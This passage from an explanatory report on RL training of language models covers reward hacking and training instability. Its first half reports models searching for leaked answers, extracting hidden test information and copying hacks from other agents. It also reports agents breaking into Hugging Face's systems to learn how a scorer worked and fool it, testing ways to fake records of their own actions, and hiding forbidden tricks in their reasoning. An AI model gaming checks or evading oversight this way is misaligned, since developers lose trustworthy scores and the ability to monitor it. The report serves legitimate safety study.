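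Nine models each attempted 20 difficult tasks three times. Typically an agent first tried to solve the problem. Once stuck, it looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted data in the project's records, and finally for another copy of the code elsewhere on the computer. Eight of the nine models searched this way on at least some tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was to check installed software on a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. No model searched on two of the easier tasks.

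Gui reports whether each kind of search occurred in at least one of a task's three runs, so the results are not hack rates. A model that searched in 30 percent of its runs would be counted as searching on about 66 percent of the tasks.

Gui interprets the searching as a shortcut that the models learned in RL environments where the answer had leaked. This fits a trace in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project as it stood at an earlier date, and that the fix might still be in the copy. But the traces show only what the models do now, not how they learned to do it. Outside a test, it is sensible for a programmer to look for an existing fix before writing a new one, and a model could have learned this from people.

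### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon.

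METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did both, in some cases by extracting information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
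| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The estimates differ so much because they depend most on the longest tasks, which show where the success rate drops to one half. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of these tasks. Counting those attempts as successes removes many of the failures needed to find that point, and the resulting estimate is far longer than any task in the test.

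None of the three ways of counting cheating attempts is clearly right. The model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate it, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to Transformer, the strictest count puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

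METR published no cheating rate for the model, but said it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says this review changed none of its conclusions.

### Do newer models hack less?

METR's comparison suggests that the problem had not faded by mid-2026, since one of the newest models cheated the most. Gui's results also allow two comparisons between older and newer models from the same developer, using nine tasks from the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM and excluding the task about the broken build. Kimi K2.7 Code searched for the answer on none of the nine, and the newer Kimi K3 did so on three. MiniMax M2.7 and the newer M3.1 Flash both searched on eight, but the newer model tried more kinds of search on each. These comparisons are rough, because the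 models in each pair differ in more than age and there were only three runs per task.

Gui also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the hacking that users reported in earlier ones, but bases this conclusion on one model and one kind of shortcut. The newer Claude Opus 5 opened the planted files in 31 percent of its runs when nobody had warned it.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, has the best comparison of two model generations. The researchers used RL to train small open models that cheat on programming tasks by making the testing program report a pass. They then showed other models up to ten of the cheating models' passing programs, written for different tasks, and asked them to write their own code. A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the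 flawed test and failed a stricter one. The table gives percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 with ten example programs.

| Situation | Opus 4.7 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, examples from a Qwen-based agent | 84.9 | 17.4 |
| Retries after a failed first attempt, same examples | 17.9 | 44.4 |
| First attempt, examples from a Gemma-based agent | 18.6 | 12.1 |
| Retries after a failed first attempt, same examples | 15.4 | 41.0 |

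Opus 5 was much less likely than Opus 4.7 to copy a hack right away but more likely to resort to one after failing, so a developer who measured only first attempts would have reported a large improvement. Selection explains part of the difference in retries, which cover only tasks on which the first program failed the flawed test. With the Qwen-based examples, Opus 4.7 had already passed most tasks by hacking. With the Gemma-based examples, the two models hacked at similar rates on the first attempt, so selection distorts the comparison less, and Opus 5 still hacked far more often in its retries.

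None of these comparisons shows a steady decline from one generation to the next.

### How a hack passes between agents

Hu and colleagues studied whether reward hacking spreads between AI agents. Software companies increasingly have several agents work on the same code, so one agent can copy another's hack. GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt, but with ten examples from a Qwen-based agent that had learned to hack, it hacked in 25 percent of the cases where it had to retry. Hacks also spread through written plans. When the Qwen-based agent planned the work and another model wrote the program, every model tested produced some hacks, compared with almost none when the planner had not learned to hack.

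The researchers then removed the original agent and let a chain of clean agents learn from one another's passing programs. Whether a hack dies out in such a chain depends on a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs in circulation are hacks, and each agent sees $k$ of these programs. The chance that it sees a hack is about $kx$. If it then copies the hack with probability $\theta$, hacks appear in a share $kx\theta$ of all attempts. Honest passing programs appear in a share $u$ of attempts. Among the passing programs of the next round, the share of hacks is therefore about

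$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\, x$$

If an agent sees five programs and copies a hack 10 percent of the time, the factor is 0.56 on easy tasks, where it solves 90 percent honestly, and the hack dies out. On hard tasks, where it solves only 30 percent honestly, the factor is 1.67, so a 2 percent share of hacks grows to 3.3 percent and then to 5.6 percent. The approximation holds only while hacks are rare, and it assumes that agents see a random sample of programs and never invent a hack themselves.

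The experimental results were consistent with this. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacks became more common along the chain, partly because the agents added comments justifying them. These comments became more persuasive with each copy.

A system of agents can also favor a hacking agent even if the other agents don't imitate it. Several models that assigned tasks chose the hacking agent more often than an otherwise identical clean one because it had more passes on its record. When a model combined programs from several agents into one, hacks remained in the result mainly when no clean agent's program had passed.

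The spread required deliberate preparation. The original agents had read synthetic documents about the testing software and then trained on a test with known flaws. When Hu and colleagues left out either step, other models copied almost nothing. In the experiments with examples, the researchers also gave other models only programs that had passed the flawed test, which favors hacks on tasks that are hard to solve honestly.

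### What else a model learns

A hack in a programming task is a nuisance for the developer, but learning to hack would be more serious if it changed how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic raised this concern in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Misalignment is called emergent when training on a narrow behavior produces broader harmful behavior that nobody trained. Hu and colleagues borrowed the study's setup, where models know ways to fool the testing program and RL then rewards them for using them. According to Hu and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers observed misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe.

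An Anthropic follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), is about a more general tendency called reward-seeking. By OpenAI's definition, a reward-seeking model forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in everyday use. Closing a loophole is enough to make a model harmless if it has merely memorized a trick, but a reward-seeker would look for another loophole.

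Developers hope that character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution, will prevent such changes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether the effects of this training survive RL that rewards breaking the constitution. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on constitutions with five rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks whose tests could be hacked.

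Without character training, the model's hack rate on one part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3 to 38 percent. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and devoting about a quarter of the RL to questions about the constitution did not reduce their hacking, even though some of these questions were about gaming a metric. Character training did help on short writing tasks with an obviously flawed scoring rule, where models that had it hacked about half as often as the ordinary model, even after RL. But on another part of ImpossibleBench, built from larger software projects, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks, apparently because these models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

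A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60 percent by then and caught up by step 120. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the reasoning included a claim that the rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The figure for the ordinary model was only 34 percent. So the character-trained models had retained their rules but learned to justify breaking them.

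Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in both experiments, although the models took harmful actions somewhat more often in a test of office-like scenarios. This agrees with the title of the study that supplied the hackable tasks, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*, by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt. However, Khursheed and colleagues also mention work by Jose and Stastny in which models that learned to hack did become misaligned. Hacking can therefore generalize to misalignment, as Anthropic reported, but it doesn't always.

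In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, every RL task could be hacked. A developer's training set contains many tasks that can't be hacked, where honest work still earns reward. Such studies show that a model can learn to hack despite its earlier training, but they don't measure how often it would do so in a normal training run. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one fairly small model and updated only a small set of added parameters.

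### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to obtain a secret text called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and the research group Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

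Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, and submitting them would have earned full marks. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by unintended means. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed primarily aimed at learning how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests of a method for faking the record of an agent's own actions.

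Reward hacking describes part of this behavior. The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the intended task, and many of them had an impossible task. But this was a test, so there was no training reward, and OpenAI's broader term, reward-seeking, better describes their effort to model a scorer. Neither term explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, or why agents that recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical joined anyway. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

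About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident does not show how often public models hack their rewards. Wijk and colleagues also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although it had powered some of the attacking agents. They warn that it made errors and that its readings tended to reflect the agents' point of view.

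### What reduces hacking

The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to cheat. In the test with planted files, even the vague warning cut the hack rates of all models except Gemini by 43 to 54 percent, and a hint about the kind of loophole brought them below 6 percent. But developers can give such a hint only for loopholes they have thought of.

Telling models not to hack works less well during RL, when hacking is rewarded. Hu and colleagues trained small models with prompts that described the tricks, ranging from prompts that requested them to prompts that forbade them. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. When models used a forbidden trick, their written reasoning often left it out or presented it as legitimate.

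Another approach, called inoculation prompting, is to ask for the hack during training. Anthropic reports that a model trained on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that requested the cheating, did not learn to hack unasked. The model probably learns to cheat when asked, so training changes its behavior less when nobody asks. This model learned from demonstrations, and inoculation may be harder in RL because the policy keeps finding new hacks.

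Developers can also repair the environments or penalize known shortcuts during training, which by the Qwen Team's own count removed nearly all hacked solutions. Gui's results show that models still look for the answer in a sealed test environment, even though they can't find it. Sealing the environment can still make scores more accurate. Gui cites a finding by the software company Cursor that one leading model had looked up most of its successful fixes and scored substantially lower without access to the project's history and the web.

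After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior. It gave no figures for the effect of this work, and said that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the problem was, and it has since added a test that cannot be solved by permissible means.

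Reviewing the finished work also reduces hacking. When Hu and colleagues asked models to check whether their own program really solved the problem, every model delivered fewer hacks, though most still delivered some. A separate AI reviewer blocked most hacks, and in several cases nearly all of them, but it also rejected some correct programs. Most reviewers missed more hacks when they could see that the program had passed the flawed test.

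METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model were caught cheating much less often, METR would have to consider whether it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, because such penalties would teach it to conceal its intentions. Checking whether this approach has worked requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release.

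## Why is RL training unstable, and what does stability cost?

An RL run can fail even when its reward is accurate. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model learns, but in RL the policy generates its own training data. A bad update leads to worse rollouts, and the next update is based on those rollouts. Scores may then stall, swing widely or collapse. Developers have remedies for all of these problems, but most take extra computing time or limit what the policy can learn.

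### Clipping and KL penalties

PPO and GRPO can use one batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping limits how much these updates change the model. With the usual setting, a token in a successful rollout stops affecting the updates once it has become 20 percent more likely, as does a token in a failed rollout once it has become 20 percent less likely.

A relative limit on how much a token's probability can change hardly restrains common tokens but holds back rare ones. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 80 percent can rise to 96 percent in one batch, while a token at 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent. Even if every batch favored it, the rare token would need 22 batches to reach 50 percent, or 16 with an upper limit of 28 percent, a common variant.

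Clipping isn't always necessary. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several clipping rules and with none. The unclipped run stayed stable and had the second-highest average score on mathematics. But it made few updates per batch, and clipping presumably matters more when developers reuse each batch many times.

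The KL penalty, which also guards against overoptimization, limits the policy's total distance from the reference policy. It penalizes every change in wording, whether or not the change is useful. If a policy goes from beginning 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly" to beginning 99 percent that way, the divergence is 4.5 nats, although the answers are no better. Choosing the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of only 3.6 nats.

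Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the trade-off directly: a strict constraint keeps the policy from exploring, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward model. They propose a looser constraint that ignores most changes in wording. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a list of numbers, and its training favors keeping whatever predicts human preference and discarding the rest. Answers that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking lay far from ordinary answers in this compressed form. The new penalty therefore grows with the distance

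$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

where $s$ is the compressed answer, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of compressed answers from the model before RL. If the list held a single number, $D$ would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A habit of writing "Certainly" should cost almost nothing, because it says little about which answer people prefer.

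The table shows, in percent, how GPT-4 compared the new penalty with a KL penalty when each was combined with InfoRM to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Test | New penalty better | Tie | KL penalty better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | 57.0 | 30.0 | 13.0 |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 40.6 | 40.8 | 18.6 |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | 30.0 | 45.8 | 24.2 |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 31.5 | 41.2 | 27.3 |

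The KL penalty hurt performance much more on helpfulness prompts than on harmlessness prompts. Training without any penalty did almost as well as the new method on helpfulness, losing 28 percent of comparisons and winning 24 percent, but it did clearly worse on harmlessness. A developer who uses one KL coefficient for both kinds of prompt may therefore give up helpfulness for protection that only the harmlessness prompts need. These results come from one AI judge, though, and a differently tuned KL penalty might have done better. The new penalty also depends on the reward model's representation of an answer, so it can miss an exploit that this representation doesn't distinguish from ordinary text.

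Many developers have dropped the KL penalty in RL with automatic checks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) omit it from all the main experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and note that the developers of the Magistral and MiniMax-M1 models did the same.

### What GRPO learns from eight attempts

GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which is the weight of that rollout in the update:

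$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when calculating the variance, which makes the success's advantage +2.47.) The advantages always add up to zero, so the single success counts as much as the seven failures together.

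| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The policy learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail or all succeed, and groups that all succeed become common as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95 percent, two thirds of groups contain no failure. Only the remaining third contributes to the update, so the update is noisier than the batch size suggests.

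Khatri and colleagues found that two simple changes raised the performance at which they estimated training would level off. They left groups whose answers all received the same reward out of the average over the batch, and they permanently removed problems that the policy had solved at least 90 percent of the time. Training went about equally well whether they divided by the standard deviation of each group, which gives a lone success its large weight, divided by that of the whole batch, or did not divide at all.

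### Entropy collapse

Groups with identical rewards also become more common when a policy stops varying its attempts. Researchers measure this variation by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the text:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy gives all the probability to one token at every step. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the agent would have taken the less likely option nearly 5 percent of the time before the drop and just over 1 percent after it.

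The decline in entropy reinforces itself because RL makes successful choices more probable, so the policy tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to find a better one. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost stopped learning.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula for the relation between entropy and performance $R$:

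$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy is zero. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, a policy that starts with an entropy of 0.3 solves 15 percent of problems, and its ceiling is 50 percent. After losing 73 percent of its entropy, it solves 42 percent of problems and has made 76 percent of the possible gain.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven openly available models with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 percent of their entropy and made 76 percent of their eventual performance gain.

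A policy's entropy falls whenever its more probable tokens also tend to have higher advantages. This is normal for a competent policy, and Cui and colleagues found that it lasted through most of training. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to this pattern.

### Does performance have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues fitted their formula to runs in which nobody tried to preserve entropy. Jin and colleagues added a reward for entropy that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that value and stayed there, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising. Accuracy eventually passed that of an ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then levelled off as its entropy collapsed. Performance can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy, and $b - a$ is not a ceiling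 for RL in general.

The formula also implies that scores and entropy move in opposite directions on every benchmark. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.89 on a programming benchmark, but on the other six it ranged from −0.15 to +0.63. They used only one base model, so the relation may be stronger in others.

Preserving entropy is difficult because too much is also harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls the opposite failure entropy explosion, in which random choices obscure the learning signal. In its experiments, raising the upper clipping limit prevented collapse, but training still stalled later. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. Developers can therefore adjust entropy by changing either limit,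 but they can easily overshoot.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, compared several remedies on the same mathematics model that Jin and colleagues used. Their own method adds successful rollouts, less than 2 percent of the total, to each batch. It samples these more randomly than usual when entropy is below a target and less randomly when it is above. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

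| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 32.6 |
| GRPO | 51.6 |
| GRPO with a weak entropy bonus | 51.7 |
| GRPO with a strong entropy bonus | 47.2 |
| DAPO, upper clipping limit of 30 percent | 51.9 |
| Upper clipping limit of 50 percent | 46.7 |
| KL-Cov | 52.4 |
| SCOPE-RL | 54.8 |

The mild versions of the simple remedies hardly helped, and the strong versions lowered scores by 4 to 5 points. KL-Cov scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO on this model and 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on two others. Cui and colleagues had reported larger improvements for their methods. The *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, an open-source RL library, lists these as 2.0 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 percent for one with 32 billion. The difference could come from the larger model or from how carefully each group tuned the method.

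SCOPE-RL did best with an intermediate entropy target, scoring 54.8 at 0.5, compared with 53.0 at 0.25 and 53.1 at 1.0. More than half of the lead over the 0.25 target came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 questions, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

In all three models that Wang and colleagues tested, entropy control increased the gain from GRPO by a little under a fifth. Entropy collapse was therefore limiting performance in these runs, but controlling it brought only a modest improvement. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) makes the larger claim that, with its own method, performance keeps improving with more data without levelling off. The inventors of each method ran these tests, and an independent comparison over much longer runs would be more convincing.

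### Rollouts from old weights

Developers usually generate rollouts on one group of chips and update the policy on another. If both groups always wait for each other, a single long rollout can leave most of the chips idle. To avoid this, developers let generation continue while the policy is being updated, so some rollouts come from weights that are several updates old, and the policy is trained on outputs it might no longer produce.

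Khatri and colleagues measured this tradeoff using PipelineRL, a method that sends new weights to the generating chips after every update, even in the middle of a rollout, and makes the training chips wait if they get too far ahead. A lead of eight updates worked best. Compared with a conventional scheme that generates a large batch and then divides it into several updates, PipelineRL levelled off at about the same performance with much less computing. At this scale, training on slightly old data saved time without measurably reducing performance.

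Reusing rollouts can also do harm that training rewards don't show. When Jin and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from one to four, training rewards rose, but average scores on new mathematics problems improved by less than 1 percent. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. With the default clipping limits, entropy also declined faster.

### Rounding errors

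The chips that generate text run software optimized for speed, which rounds numbers at different points than the software on the chips that calculate gradients. The two groups of chips therefore calculate slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and GRPO treats rollouts from one policy as if they came from another.

Small differences add up over a long rollout, because the rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose the two programs disagree by a random 1 percent on each token. Over 10,000 tokens, the errors partly cancel, but their probabilities for the whole rollout still typically differ by a factor of almost 3. If the disagreement were only 0.1 percent but always in the same direction, the factor would be about 22,000.

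*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but represents them coarsely. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, it is about 1.00098, so rounding errors are eight times smaller. FP16 covers a much narrower range, but standard software can compensate for that.

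Qi and colleagues report that switching to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and models. The format had no clear effect when the model was only answering questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.9 percent on the 2024 AIME in BF16, 30.9 percent in FP16 and 28.4 percent in a more precise 32-bit format. The benefit in RL therefore seems to come from the agreement between the two programs rather than from precision itself.

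The alternative is to correct the update. Importance sampling multiplies each rollout's weight by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)}$$

so that rollouts count for more if the training program considers them more likely than the generating program did. This is correct on average, but a few rollouts with enormous ratios can dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the ratio or discard extreme cases, which reintroduces some error. Common implementations also need an additional pass through the model. Qi and colleagues put this at about 25 percent of the training cost, and the correction still leaves the policy tuned to the training program when users will run it on the other one.

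Researchers disagree about how fundamental the rounding errors are. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a system in which the two programs agree exactly. Comparisons with it show that mismatch alone can destabilize training, though carefully tuned corrections came close to matching the system. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch grows as noisy updates push the model into a bad region. It proposes lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, as soon as answers suddenly become longer, and reports that this kept training stable and suppressed the mismatch. Both accounts can be right if rounding errors start the problem and large updates amplify it. However, smaller updates may also slow learning.

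Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding errors. They contain many sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.4999, a rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through different parameters. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay, which records the router's choices during generation and repeats them in training.

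When Khatri and colleagues calculated only the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, the estimated ceiling on its success rate rose from 52 to 61 percent. In their finished recipe, which included other safeguards, removing this change made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters, but the change still helped Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues cite other work in which the same change did not prevent collapse, so developers can't assume that a fix for one setup will work in another.

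### Does RL make models forget?

RL can make a model lose earlier abilities, but it seems to do so less than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its original policy on the new task, measured by KL divergence.

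RL tends to change a model less than imitating example answers does, because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem one way 20 percent of the time and another way 1 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. The nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the two solutions in the same proportion and diverges from the original model by 1.6 nats. If the example answers all use the rarer solution, a policy that imitates them also always succeeds, but it diverges by 4.6 nats.

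Wang and colleagues also found little forgetting in the usual sense. After GRPO training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 86.3 to 89.3 percent on a set of science questions and from 50.0 to 58.2 percent on a broad knowledge test. Some of this gain may reflect better habits in answering test questions, which the base model had little practice with.

However, a policy can solve fewer problems over many attempts even as its average score rises. Before RL, the same model solved 24 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 22, although its success rate on a single attempt rose from 8 to 17 percent. On the 2025 AIME, the number solved fell from 22 to 19, while the single-attempt success rate rose from 5 to 8 percent. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but apparently removed some rare solutions.

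SCOPE-RL, which preserves entropy, solved 26 and 23 problems. But all AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that varies its answers widely will sometimes guess correctly in 1,024 attempts, and some of the lost solutions may have been lucky guesses.

### Predictable training at 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues provide the best evidence that engineering can remove much of the instability. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.2 million at an assumed price of $3 per hour, to compare ways of training on mathematics problems with automatic checks. They described each run by a curve for the success rate on problems held back from training:

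$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to make half of the total gain. The exponent $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 2, the policy has made 80 percent of its total gain when $C$ is twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94 percent when $C$ is four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

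Some designs became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The researchers combined the best of the stable ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, which contains only existing methods. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for the RL of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours was accurate up to 45,000.

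Reverting any single part of ScaleRL to its ordinary version changed the ceiling very little but usually made training less efficient. With the older DAPO loss function, for instance, $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, the policy would need about 16 percent more compute to make 90 percent of its gain, which is a noticeable but manageable increase.

The smooth curves describe success on problems similar to those in training, with answers that a program could check. When batches were small, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving even though this success rate kept rising. In the ByteDance experiments by Shen and colleagues, scores on tasks that used a reward model trained on preferences peaked after about 2,100 steps. ScaleRL's longest run lasted 7,400 steps. Being able to train for that long offers little benefit if the reward stops being useful after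 2,100 steps, and the extra steps give the policy more time to exploit the reward model.

Predictability may not extend to every kind of task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves to agents in the game Craftax and tests those curves at 10 to 100 times the compute. The fits were accurate, but no single straight-line relation on a logarithmic scale held throughout training. The paper therefore argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. Its agents learned a game, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

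### What sets the ceiling?

The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured depended on the training recipe. Larger batches and longer rollouts raised them, and the more precise last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. That increase was too large to be chance, since the estimate varied by only about 2 percentage points between identical runs. A developer who had stopped at 52 percent might have mistaken a limit caused by rounding errors for the limit of RL.

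The base model also affects how well RL works. Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the better it performs after a given amount of RL. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) proposes that the data, the verifier and the model's architecture can raise the ceiling, while the loss function and numerical precision mainly affect efficiency. This fits the tests in which Khatri and colleagues removed one part of the finished recipe, but in their earlier tests, precision and the loss function both changed the ceiling.

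Estimating a ceiling is also difficult in principle. Early in a run, when $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

$$R(C) - R_0 \;\approx\; (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

If $B$ is 2, doubling the total gain and raising $C_{\text{mid}}$ by 41 percent leaves this expression unchanged. A policy heading for a gain of 30 points could therefore have the same early results as one heading for 60. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably without runs long enough to level off. The longest runs by Khatri and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem, but many smaller studies stop much earlier.

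Some runs may not have a visible ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve, which levels off, with a straight line that rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both fitted the observed scores well, but when training continued, the S-curve predicted some runs and benchmarks better and the straight line predicted others better.

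## Have these constraints slowed AI development?

Most experiments so far used small models, so they can't show whether reward hacking, costly feedback or unstable training slowed the largest developers. There is more direct evidence from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their RL and OpenAI canceled a release.

| When (2026) | What stopped | How long | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
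| February | Anthropic's RL run for Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training discarded | Reward hacking |
| April | Changes to Anthropic's RL environments | About a month | Faulty environments and disorderly software |
| Summer | OpenAI's RL for models meant for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Not stated | Security, monitoring and evidence of safe behavior |
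| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Monitoring, after models broke into real systems |
| From September 20 | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached the internet |
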